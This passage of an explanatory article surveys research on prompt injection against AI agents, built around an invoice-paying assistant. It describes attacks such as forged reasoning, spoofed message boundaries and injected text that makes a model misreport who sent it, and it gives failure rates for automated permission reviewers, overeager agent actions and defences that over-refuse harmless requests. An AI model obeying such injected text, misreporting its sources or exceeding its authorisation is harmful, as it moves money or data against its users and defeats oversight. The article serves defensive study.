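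The models seemed to respond to the style of the forgeries rather than their argument. Forgeries that gave absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. But when another model rewrote the forgeries in ordinary language and kept their argument, success fell from 61% to 10%, and average CoTness fell from 79% to 29%. In gpt-oss-20b, replacing only the most characteristic two-word phrase reduced success to 42%, and turning clipped fragments into normal sentences reduced it to 26%.

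This is strong evidence that the wording matters apart from the argument, but weaker evidence that confusion about roles is the reason, because plain language may also make a bad argument easier to recognise.

Another experiment kept the harmful command fixed and changed only the text around it. The researchers wrote 212 frames that attributed the command to the user, to a tool, or to nobody. They placed the framed commands in web pages and ran gpt-oss-20b as an agent 1,000 times. The attack succeeded in 2% of runs where the command's Userness was lowest and in 70% where it was highest. Frames that named the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Stating in plain text that the user had written something was often enough to change how the model represented it.

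Userness also predicted success among frames that claimed the same role. In the researchers' statistical model, a ten-percentage-point rise in userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. The agent result comes from a single language model with 20 billion parameters. It also shows only a correlation between confusion and success, because the researchers changed the text and never changed the hidden state directly.

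### Newer models use content and structure

The newest OpenAI models that Ye and colleagues attacked belonged to the GPT-5 family. Edelman and colleagues tested later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with an attack they call role spoofing, in which text in a tool result imitates both the boundary between two messages and the kind of request a user would make. They ran the attack in AgentDojo's simulated office. Because a model may refuse a harmful task whoever asks, they also measured how often each model did the same tasks when the user asked directly.

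| Model | Carried out when the user asked | Carried out when injected | Injected as a share of asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

For four of the six models, it made little difference whether the user or a stranger had asked. In a second test with everyday tasks such as forwarding an email, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). The researchers let the attacker insert any characters, but a real email tool might remove or escape some. That might help, though Choi and colleagues found in a related attack that models often misread escaped text.

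To find out which cues the models were using, Edelman and colleagues gave them finished conversations and asked whether a passage came from a tool. Some conversations contained misleading content, such as a user's message copied into a tool result. Others contained random web text, where only a fake message boundary could mislead the model. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes when the content was misleading. Misleading content almost never misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake boundaries did mislead it. Style therefore doesn't fully explain how these models work out who is speaking.

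Training a model to resist misleading content did not teach it to resist fake boundaries, or the reverse. The open model Qwen3.5-27B at first failed completely on both kinds of conversation. After training against misleading content, it did very well on new examples of that kind but was still fooled by fake boundaries in its own family's format. Training against fake boundaries gave it no protection from misleading content. A miniature model built for the study showed how this can happen. It first inferred the role of a passage from nearby words, but after training against misleading words, it relied on the nearest text that looked like a role label, whether or not the label was real. Training a model against known attacks may likewise only replace one weakness with another.

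### Knowing the source without acting on it

These experiments suggest that injection works because the model misidentifies the source of the text. But *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, October 2026) found that a model can encode the source correctly without that information determining how it acts.

Their probe classified commands as either instructions to follow or data. In one prompt, the user asked the model to carry out a sum, and in another to summarise a note containing the same sum. The researchers varied the quotation marks separately so that the probe could not rely on them. Even when the link between quotation marks and role was reversed from training, the probe achieved an AUROC of 0.924 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 for Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.508, barely better than guessing.

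The researchers then used causal tracing, which means changing a hidden state during a run to see whether the action changes. They took pairs of requests, one for the weather and one for a calculation, and copied part of the hidden state from the weather run into the calculation run. If $h$ is the original state, $h^D$ the state from the other run, and $\mathbf{d}$ the direction in which the states for instructions and data differ on average, the altered state is

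$$h' = h + P(h^D - h), \qquad P = \mathbf{d}\mathbf{d}^{\top}.$$

This replaces only the component along $\mathbf{d}$. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the change never made the model switch tools at the tested layers from 8 to 16, but it did so in 82% to 98% of cases at layers 18 to 22. The probe could already read the role at earlier layers, where changes along the same direction had little effect on the choice of tool.

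The result is hard to interpret because both requests came from a user, so the two runs differed in the tool they needed but not in who was speaking. The direction probably also carries information about the tool by the later layers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures how sensitive the model is to this edit and doesn't establish how an unaltered model decides.

Their tests on attacks give clearer evidence. In 240 attacks on an agent using a simulated Slack, a workplace chat program, adjusting the hidden state along the role direction left the success rate near its original 34.6%. Adjusting it along a different direction, based on the contrast between earlier successful and failed attacks, reduced the rate to 21.2%. The probe could read a distinction between instruction and data, but adjusting that distinction was therefore not the most effective way to change the outcome.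 The second direction was not a general remedy either. Directions learned from one channel did little in another, and in a test on Llama-3.1-8B, a fixed direction failed to reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which the attacker had revised to get past the defence.

These findings are compatible with those of Ye and colleagues, because the sums in the probe's prompts did not imitate anyone. A model may correctly identify the source of plain text but still mistake a good imitation of its user for the user. Even when its hidden state records the right source, something else may determine what the model does.

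### Defences that react to appearances

If a model doesn't reliably act on the source of a text, training it to resist attacks may teach it to react to how attacks usually look. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) tested for this using only harmless inputs. It compared ordinary versions of Llama 3 and Mistral with versions trained with StruQ or SecAlign, and also tested five separate filters that inspect text before a model reads it.

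In one test, each prompt contained two unrelated exam questions. The ordinary Llama 3 refused the second question 4% of the time. The StruQ version refused it 90% of the time, although it refused only 6% of first questions. For Mistral with SecAlign, refusals rose from 1.1% for the first question to 89.6% for the second. The models had apparently learned to treat later text in a prompt as suspect, which makes sense because one of the two attacks in SecAlign's training adds a second question after the legitimate text. As a result, an employee who asks for two things in one message may get only the first.

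The researchers also tested 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. In their results, refusals rose by 40 to 50 percentage points only in two filters, ProtectAIv2 and LakeraGuard, although the paper says that a single such word causes increases of that size in both trained models and filters. Refusals by the trained models changed much less, and Mistral with SecAlign refused none of these prompts. Removing the words reduced ProtectAIv2's refusals from 53.9% to 23.8%, but LakeraGuard's only from 58.5% to 47.7%, so LakeraGuard must have been reacting mostly to something else.

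The study shows that a refusal is poor evidence that a model has identified a stranger's instruction. This fits the earlier result in which SecAlign training made a model more likely to send an unauthorised email when the request contained no recognisable attack. The study does not show that the defences fail to stop attacks, because no input contained one.

### Which models the findings cover

According to the role-confusion study, the causal-tracing study and the study of trained defences, good behaviour on familiar examples does not show that a model acts on the true source of a text. The three studies tested different models and located the problem in different places.

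| Study | What it tested | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Roles in hidden states | gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Ye and colleagues | Forged reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini, three sizes of GPT-5, GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct, MiniMax-M2 |
| Yu and colleagues | Hidden states and edits to them | Qwen-2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B |
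| Li and colleagues | Refusals of harmless text | Llama 3 and Mistral with StruQ or SecAlign, and five filters |
| Edelman and colleagues | Role spoofing in AgentDojo | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Nobody has shown that all these findings hold for the newest models. Edelman and colleagues' results are evidence that imitating a user still worked on leading models in 2026, but they aren't evidence that those models' hidden states show the confusion Ye and colleagues describe. Outside researchers can't read the hidden states of closed models, and the open models whose states these studies examined have at most about 120 billion parameters. Developers may also have trained their latest models to resist forged reasoning since Ye and colleagues published that attack, though the tests on Qwen3.5-27B give reason to doubt that such training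 would protect against other imitations.

### Why the model's own account does not settle authorship

Suppose the invoice assistant makes a payment that nobody at the firm remembers ordering. When the employee asks why, it says the employee told it to. If the model mistook a supplier's text for the employee's, this answer would repeat the mistake.

Edelman and colleagues tested whether asking a model who sent a passage could reveal an attack. At first this worked very well, because the models named the wrong sender for part of a tool result only when that part was an injection that had misled them. The researchers then added a request to the injected text that the model attribute the whole message to the tool if asked. The attack still worked, but Gemma 4 31B now named the wrong sender for almost none of these injections, and Qwen3.5-27B for only 25%. An attacker who expects the question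 can therefore influence the answer, so even a correct answer does not show that the model acted on the right source.

The assistant's visible reasoning doesn't settle who authored an action either. In the attacks by Ye and colleagues, the model's reasoning adopted a conclusion that an outsider had written, so a reader would have seen what looked like the model's own decision. Some providers also show only a summary of the reasoning. Ye and colleagues warn that if developers respond by training models to distrust anything that resembles reasoning, a model that can't tell its own reasoning from a forgery would have to distrust both. Its written reasoning would then be a less reliable explanation of what it does.

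Probes are harder to mislead in this way. Edelman and colleagues trained one on artificial conversations made of random tokens, then compared its output for each passage with the role recorded by the software. This comparison separated clean conversations from those with role spoofing almost perfectly, including those where the injection had manipulated the model's answer. The method can't detect an attack that doesn't imitate another speaker, such as a false account number on an invoice. It also requires access to hidden states, which a firm renting a closed model doesn't have. The firm can still keep the software's record of which channel delivered each passage. A forged message cannot alter this record, because the model isn't involved in making it, but the record doesn't show which passage led to the payment.

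## Limiting what outside text can make an agent do

If the invoice firm can't rely on the model to work out who is speaking, it can restrict what the assistant can do regardless of the speaker. These restrictions belong in the ordinary software around the model, where the wording of an email can't change them. Training has not removed the need for them. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

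The strictest restriction removes a capability. A milder one leaves the agent all its tools but tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks certain uses of it. The mildest requires approval from a person or a second model before the agent acts.

### Removing a capability

An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads text that strangers can write, and can send information out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises users never to combine all three. The third ability is easy to overlook, because an agent can send out a stolen password by putting it in a web address it opens, the address of an image it loads, or a link it shows the user. According to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers therefore let an agent automatically open only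 addresses that are already publicly indexed.

Willison distrusts the alternative, filtering out attacks, because sellers of filters typically claim to catch about 95% of them, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent fifty emails would have about a 92% chance ($1 - 0.95^{50}$) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker who learns from failed ones may do even better. An agent with no way to send data out won't leak it, however many times the attacker tries.

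Willison's condition concerns stolen data, whereas the thief in case 2 wants a payment. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to actions. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

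If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised, for example by having a person approve its actions. The invoice assistant has all three, since it reads strangers' mail, has access to the firm's bank account and can make payments. The firm could let it read mail only from known suppliers, but a thief who had broken into a supplier's mailbox could still reach the assistant. The assistant also needs the bank account to do its job. That leaves restricting payments to recipients who are approved in advance or confirmed by a person. The firm's delegation rule already does this by allowing payments only to account numbers in the supplier register.

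An agent may also change its configuration during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the web without access to internal systems, then loses its ability to communicate before it gains that access. It can't start communicating again, because its context now contains both text from the web and the firm's secrets.

The rule is meant to prevent only the worst outcomes. An assistant that reads mail but can't pay anyone may still repeat a false claim that a supplier has changed banks, and an employee who believes the summary may pay the thief. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's answer among the lower-consequence outcomes that the rule doesn't cover, although the firm would lose the same 4,800 euros. The rule is also coarse, since it treats everything in a session alike. The firm doesn't mind if the assistant both reads mail and makes payments, as long as the contents of an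 email don't determine who gets the money.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control can express that distinction. It attaches a label to every value, passes the label on to whatever the software computes from that value, and checks the labels before each tool call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) set out the method for agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* and describe FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft.

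The simplest label says whether a value is trusted or untrusted. A more detailed one lists everyone who may have written it. If $W(x)$ is the set of possible writers of $x$, a value $z$ computed from $x$ and $y$ gets the label

$$W(z) = W(x) \cup W(y).$$

A reply that the assistant composes from the employee's request and a supplier's email therefore has both the employee and the supplier as possible writers. Labels for secrecy list the permitted readers and combine the other way:

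$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y).$$

Only someone who may read both documents may read a summary of the two.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. One allows a consequential action only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. The other allows the agent to send information only to people with permission to read it. The second policy alone doesn't stop an email from steering the agent, but it limits what the agent can leak.

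It is hard to compute labels for a language model's output because, unlike with a program that adds two numbers, nobody can reliably tell which inputs shaped the result. To be safe, the system assumes they all did and gives the output the combined labels of the entire context. Once the assistant has read one email from a stranger, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, and a strict policy blocks every payment. Designers therefore try to keep strangers' text away from the model that chooses the actions.

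### CaMeL separates planning from reading

Willison had earlier proposed dividing an agent into two models. *Language-Based Agent Control* describes one as privileged, with tools but no sight of untrusted data, and the other as quarantined, reading that data without any tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds a complete system on this division. If the employee tells the assistant to pay the invoices that are due, it works roughly as follows:

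1. The planning model receives the request and the descriptions of the tools, but no mail. It writes a short program in a restricted language similar to Python, which fetches the invoices, extracts the amount and account number from each and makes the payments.
2. A special interpreter runs this program. It fetches the emails and labels them with their origin.
3. The quarantined model reads each email and fills in fields for the amount and the account number. The planning model doesn't see what it wrote.
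4. The interpreter labels the contents of both fields as coming from the email.
5. Before each payment, the interpreter compares the labels with the firm's policy and either makes the payment or blocks it.

In case 1, where the employee asks only for a summary, the program contains no payment, and an email cannot add one. The email can still distort the summary, because the quarantined model reads it and may follow instructions in it. CaMeL prevents a control-flow attack without having to detect it, which is why the Frontier Model Forum calls its guarantees deterministic.

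The planning model has to write its program without seeing what the program will find, which makes some ordinary tasks difficult. He et al. used AgentDojo's simulated workplaces to measure the effect. Their own defence, which re-runs a step with the outside text weakened, competes with CaMeL, so they are not neutral.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL | Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | Llama 3.3 70B, CaMeL |
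|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 57.6% | 38.0% | 59.8% | 37.0% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 42.7% | 42.5% | 47.7% | 39.3% |
| Successful attacks | 16.9% | 0% | 15.5% | 0% |
| Tokens per task | 12,735 | 149,299 | 23,237 | 92,962 |
| Time per task | 11 seconds | 165 seconds | 14 seconds | 105 seconds |

The rates under attack are averages over four standard attacks. CaMeL stopped all four, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by about 20 percentage points when there was no attack. Under attack, the Gemini agent completed as many tasks with CaMeL as without it, because attacks often prevented the undefended agent from finishing its work.

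He and colleagues report that CaMeL uses about five times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Their detailed figures, from runs under one of the four attacks, give a ratio of four for Llama and nearly twelve for Gemini. Neither model is recent, and a model that writes better programs would probably fail fewer tasks with CaMeL.

Looser separation interferes less with ordinary tasks. IPIGuard, another system in the comparison, also plans the tool calls in advance but lets the agent use any tool that only reads. With Gemini, it completed 73.9% of ordinary tasks, more than the undefended agent, partly because the fixed plan kept the model from stopping to ask for the current time. But between 1.8% and 4.9% of attacks succeeded.

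### FIDES and a choice from a short list

FIDES lets the planning model see tool results as it works, but only the trusted ones. When a result contains an untrusted field, the software stores the content under a variable name and shows the model only the name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the content.

Sometimes the agent's next step depends on what the untrusted text says. In one example from Costa and colleagues, the user wants a calendar event if any of three emails asks for a meeting. FIDES can have a quarantined model read the emails and return only a yes or a no, which the planning model may look at. A second query extracts the date and participants into another variable, which is passed to the calendar tool without the planning model reading it. The label on the first answer records that it is a yes or a no, and a policy can accept such an answer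 where it would reject free text, because an attacker can hardly fit an injection into one bit.

The same method would make case 3 manageable. The employee has told the assistant to do whatever an email asks, so no planner can write the program in advance. A quarantined model could read the email and choose from a list such as "pay an invoice", "answer a question" and "something else". The sender could then influence which item the model chooses but couldn't add one to the list. Even a one-word answer can still do great harm, though. If the model is asked whether the head of accounts has approved a payment, a false yes is enough to send the money to a thief.

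In AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o. FIDES let 21 through when it used variables without policy checks, and none when it used both. The test favored FIDES, because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used. A firm has no list of future attacks, so it has to rely on its own inventory of who can write to each field.

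One of the benchmark's banking tasks shows how wrongly labelling data as trusted can let outsiders influence an agent. The user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent couldn't see the transactions' subject lines, which were untrusted, but it could see the amounts and dates, which the researchers had labelled as trusted. It judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password, without breaking any policy. Anyone who could cause a large transaction might have triggered the same change.

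FIDES's formal guarantee for secrets also has a gap. It covers data that moves directly from one place to another, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools. If an assistant writes to a lawyer only when a secret file mentions a lawsuit, anyone who sees that it sent the message can infer what the file mentions. Costa and colleagues accept this because a rule against all such inferences would forbid most useful actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that the guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they largely are in language models.

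### Tracing the false account number

For the payment in case 2, a system with labels would record these origins:

| Value | Origin | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay invoices that are due | Employee's request | Trusted |
| Amount, 4,800 euros | Email | Outside text |
| New account number | Email | Outside text |
| Old account number | Supplier register | Trusted |

Whether the thief gets the money depends on the policy. In several of their examples, Costa and colleagues require only that trusted input determine the choice of tool. That policy allows the payment, because the employee did ask for invoices to be paid. Separating planning from reading therefore protects against a data-flow attack only if the policy also covers the arguments. A policy that requires every argument to be trusted would block the theft along with every honest invoice, since the amount always comes from the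 supplier.

The firm's delegation rule avoids this by treating the two fields differently. Ordinary software can compare the amount with the order and then mark it as acceptable, a step called endorsement. The rule doesn't allow this for the new account number, so the software blocks the payment. It can also report that the number came from this particular email, which mostly answers the question of who chose the recipient.

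But the label doesn't show whether the number is false. If the supplier really has changed banks, its new number gets the same label as the thief's. And if a thief persuaded a member of staff last month to alter the register, his number now counts as trusted. Staff still need to phone the supplier, and the labels mainly help them see when to do so.

Labels are more helpful against attacks that disguise where a text came from. FIDES can carry labels over to stored data, so an account number that the assistant saved as a note in March would still be marked in April as coming from an email. The forged records that Choi and colleagues put inside emails don't remove the label either. The quarantined model may attribute the second message to the head of accounts, but whatever it extracts keeps the label of the email's body.

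### When everything counts as outside text

Labels of this kind only accumulate. An untrusted email marks the summary made from it, the summary marks the reply, and the reply marks the note about it. Researchers call this label creep, and it can leave an agent unable to do ordinary work. Costa and colleagues measured the effect with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking:

| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent with labels and policy | FIDES with policy |
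|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted fields recovered some of the lost tasks in every area except travel, where the policy already allowed many tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text. On average, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same policy. It still completed only about 50%, compared with 84% for the agent without a policy. Part of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o's poor handling of variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the completion rate for travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

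A better model can't recover all of it. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions there. Reading the file marks the context as untrusted, and the policy then blocks the transfer. Costa and colleagues regard these failures as intended. In these tasks, as in case 3, the user had left the decision to a document, so they would see the assistant refuse to do as it was told.

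A firm with several agents can slow the spread of labels by changing how the agents exchange results. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of abstract tasks, without a language model, and counted how many tool calls ended up with a sensitive label. Their labels marked secrets, but labels for outside text spread by the same rule. The fewest calls ended up with the label when agents that needed each other's results could exchange them directly. When all messages passed through a central coordinator, it picked up labels and passed them on. With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of twenty, using a coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points compared with direct exchange.

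Spreading the work over more agents also helped, as did restricting the sensitive tools to a few of them. But more agents mean more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 connections and twenty have 190. Gregory and colleagues conclude that good design reduces label creep but can't prevent it, so a system also needs some way to remove labels.

One way to remove unnecessary labels is to estimate which inputs the model used. *Sightline* (2026) does this for each tool call and keeps only the labels of inputs whose content it estimates reached the output. On an AgentDojo agent running on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, compared with 38.3% for the best of seven other methods. In 3.9% of episodes it missed an input whose content had reached the output, though no attack in the test got past the policy as a result.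 This is a substantial gain, but a rule that always held now depends on an estimate that is sometimes wrong, and an attacker could look for the cases where it errs.

The agent can also ask a person to lift the restriction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) cites work that takes labels into account during planning, so that the agent runs into fewer restrictions and asks less often.

### What an approval request has to show

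When the policy blocks the payment to the new account, the assistant can ask the employee to approve it. Approval seems to make the payment the employee's own action only if the employee understood what they were approving. For example, someone who lets Claude in Chrome click an unspecified element, as in the test by Choi and colleagues, hasn't decided to buy anything.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed approval designs and found that most products show a raw command on a single line. Some ask only whether to allow the action, so the user has to guess what they are approving. Even a complete command may not show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains. Problems with user review contributed to the incidents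 in 105 of the study's 290 reports. In 80 of those reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative, so a few involved both.

For an approval to count as the employee's decision to pay, the request should show:

- the effect in the world, here who will receive how much money in which account;
- where each important detail came from, especially the payee;
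- what differs from the firm's records or the employee's instructions;
- which checks nobody has carried out yet;
- any earlier steps that change what this one amounts to.

Actions that are harmless on their own can be harmful in combination. An assistant may be allowed to open the payroll and to email a supplier, but not to do one after the other. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the most complete of four approval screens links a proposed action to the relevant earlier ones and shows their combined consequence.

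For case 2, the request could read: "Pay 4,800 euros to a new account for this supplier? The account number comes from an email received today and differs from the register. Nobody has called the supplier to confirm it." An employee who agrees has decided to pay the new account knowing that it may be the wrong one, though the firm's rule would still require the call. If the request had said only "Allow the payment tool?", the employee would have decided that some payment could go ahead, and whoever wrote the email would have decided who received it.

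Software should assemble this description from the labels and the actual arguments of the call. If the model writes it, the email that influenced the payment may also influence the description.

### Approval fatigue

A good permission request does little if the user approves it without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic tested this more directly by showing a dangerous command to 1,053 testers as they worked. According to a summary by Hyrax, only 143 of them (13.6%) stopped it. About 17% stopped it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands.

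Anthropic sells the automated check, and testers may be less careful than people looking after their own files, but neither point easily explains the decline over a session. That decline suggests that an approval given after fifty routine requests is poor evidence that the user considered the action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers' habits, also hypothesizes that people review requests less closely as a session goes on.

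People seem to review an agent's plans more carefully than its individual requests. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of proposed plans, compared with about 3% of individual requests. Some of these rejections must come from developers who simply prefer another approach, but users who reject plans this often have presumably read them. A firm could have the employee approve one plan for the day's invoices and use software such as CaMeL's interpreter to enforce it. The employee would then need to decide only on departures from the plan, such as a new account number.

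The other common response is to turn the requests off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that skips all of them and calls it unsafe in most situations. According to the study of file incidents, some users knowingly accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests per session.

### Automated permission checks

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a second model that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user. This is the default in Claude Code on most paid plans. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits its access to files and the network. When the agent needs to go beyond those limits, the second model decides whether to allow it. Adding the reviewer doesn't change the limits themselves.

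Both companies have measured how often their checks fail. gu-log (2026) summarises Anthropic's tests, and Vaughan (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, reports OpenAI's. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate stress test of Claude Code, with 128 scenarios that varied in how much an action would affect and how risky the environment was. An "overeager" action goes beyond what the user authorised, even if nobody attacked the agent.

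| Check | Test | Should have stopped but allowed | Should have allowed but stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real tool calls | | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | |
| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | |
| Claude Code, stress test | 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Codex | Overeager actions | 9.7% | |
| Codex | Prompt injections | 0.7% | |

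The two results for overeager actions in Claude Code, 17% and 81%, differ by more than sampling error can explain. Anthropic's 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 30%. The 81% comes from a stress test whose scenarios were designed to tempt the agent into exceeding its permission. Another Claude model judged the results, and people verified them. The stress test doesn't measure how often the check fails in everyday use, but it does show that a low error rate on one collection of actions may not carry over to another. That is also a reason for caution about the 0.7% for prompt injections in Codex.

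Anthropic's check works in two stages. The first stage alone would have stopped 8.5% of the legitimate calls and missed 1.8% of the artificial data thefts. Both stages together stopped only 0.4% of the legitimate calls but missed 5.7% of the thefts. At the 8.5% rate, a session with 200 legitimate calls would have about 17 needless stops, and users would probably go back to approving everything or switch the check off.

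OpenAI reports that when Codex's reviewer rejects an action and explains why, the agent finds an acceptable way to continue in more than half of cases. An agent that keeps trying might also find a way around the reviewer, so OpenAI stops the run after repeated refusals. Vaughan says that using the reviewer causes about 200 times fewer interruptions than manual approval.

With a reviewer in place, the user no longer decides on individual actions. At most, the user has chosen the reviewer and accepted its rules, so the reviewer's approval is weaker evidence of what the user wanted than the user's own informed approval. The reviewer may also lack the information it needs to spot a problem. In case 2, it would see the right supplier, the right amount and an instruction to pay, and without the supplier register it would have no good reason to block the payment.

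The firm should therefore keep its fixed rule for the payee and use a reviewer for actions that no fixed rule covers well, such as replies to suppliers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* similarly proposes matching permissions to the risk of each action, so that low-risk actions proceed automatically and some are never allowed. The assistant would then contact the employee mainly about changed accounts and unusual requests, which should be rare enough for the employee to read properly.

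## Testing what caused a proposed action

The reviewers in Claude Code and Codex check whether a proposed action is acceptable. A firm can also test why the agent proposed it. If the invoice assistant proposes a payment, the software can rewrite the day's emails to keep the facts but remove any instructions, then check whether the assistant still proposes the payment. If it doesn't, the wording of an email probably caused the proposal. Otherwise, the employee's request and the facts were enough to prompt it.

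He and colleagues call this causal attribution, and they built AttriGuard to do it. A filter that looks for injections has to recognise an attack however it is worded. In one of their examples, the attacker's text describes a company procedure that requires collecting all the firm's Slack messages and sending them to an outside address. The text has none of the usual signs of an injection, and it got past PromptArmor, a defence in which a language model removes suspicious instructions. Causal attribution only has to show that the agent wouldn't have sent the messages unless the text had told it to, whether or not the text looks like an attack.

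### The control effect

Let $p_t(c)$ be the probability that the agent proposes the tool call $c$ at step $t$, given everything it has read. Let $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ be the same probability if the outside text could inform the agent but not direct it. The control effect of the outside text on the call is

$$\text{CE}_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c).$$

Suppose that in case 1, where the employee wants only a summary, the assistant would propose the payment with probability 0.90 after reading the email as written and 0.02 after reading a weakened version. With natural logarithms, the control effect is

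$$\log 0.90 - \log 0.02 = \log 45 \approx 3.8.$$

Suppose instead that the employee asked the assistant to pay the invoices that are due, and the supplier's invoice is honest. The probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.90, giving a control effect of about 0.05. These values are illustrative. The email's wording made the payment about 6% more likely in this example, compared with 45 times as likely in the first.

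Nobody can compute the control effect exactly. Companies that offer closed models usually don't reveal the probability of a tool call, and there is no perfect way to stop a text from directing the agent while keeping all its information. Deleting only the passages that made the agent propose the payment would require knowing which passages those were, which is what the test is supposed to find out. AttriGuard avoids this circularity by rewriting all outside text in the same way, whatever call the agent has proposed. Instead of using the two probabilities, it checks whether the agent still proposes an equivalent call when given the rewritten text.

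### Replaying the agent's step

AttriGuard checks every step at which the agent wants to use a tool:

1. The agent reads its full context and proposes one or more tool calls.
2. A second language model rewrites any tool results that have arrived since the last check.
3. The software assembles another context with the same user request and the same past actions, but with the rewritten results in place of the originals. The agent's own model proposes a next step from this context.
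4. The software compares the two proposals. If a call has an equivalent in the replay, it goes ahead with its original arguments. Otherwise AttriGuard blocks it and gives the agent an empty result, with a warning to keep to the user's task.

The replay keeps the past actions fixed because two complete runs would soon differ for harmless reasons. For instance, an assistant might open the emails in a different order, and by the tenth step nobody could tell whether a difference came from an injection. With the same history, most differences should come from the rewriting, although the model's randomness can still cause some.

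The rewriting has three levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

- Level 1 turns structured data into ordinary sentences. Agents make tool calls in structured formats, so text that already has such a format may prompt a call.
- Level 2 also puts commands into the third person. "Pay 4,800 euros today" would become "The text says that 4,800 euros should be paid today."
- Level 3 also weakens stated reasons. A claim that the assistant must pay before it can finish the summary would become a claim that the payment is relevant to the summary.

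Amounts, names and account numbers are supposed to survive all three levels.

To decide whether two calls are equivalent, the software first looks for a call to the same tool in the replay and blocks the original if there is none. If the tool and all the arguments match, the original call goes ahead. If only the tool matches, a language model is given the user's task and the competing calls, and decides whether the original fits the task. This last step is necessary because an agent rarely words a reply the same way twice. The judging model doesn't receive the emails, so an attacker can influence it only through the arguments of the call.

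It would be cheaper to let the agent work from the rewritten text all the time. But a rewrite can blur a detail that the agent needs, so AttriGuard uses it only for checking. He and colleagues compared several versions of the system, using GPT-4.1-mini and one kind of attack:

| Version | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 76.5% | 12.2% |
| Level 2, the default | 70.6% | 0% |
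| Level 3 | 67.7% | 0% |
| Level 2, accepting only exact matches | 64.7% | 0% |
| Agent acts on the rewritten text directly | 61.8% | 0% |

The percentages for ordinary tasks are consistent with a set of only 34 tasks, in which case one task is worth about three percentage points. The ranking of the versions that stopped every attack is therefore uncertain. The result for level 1 is clearer, because many attacks still worked after it turned structured data into sentences.

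### How well AttriGuard stopped attacks

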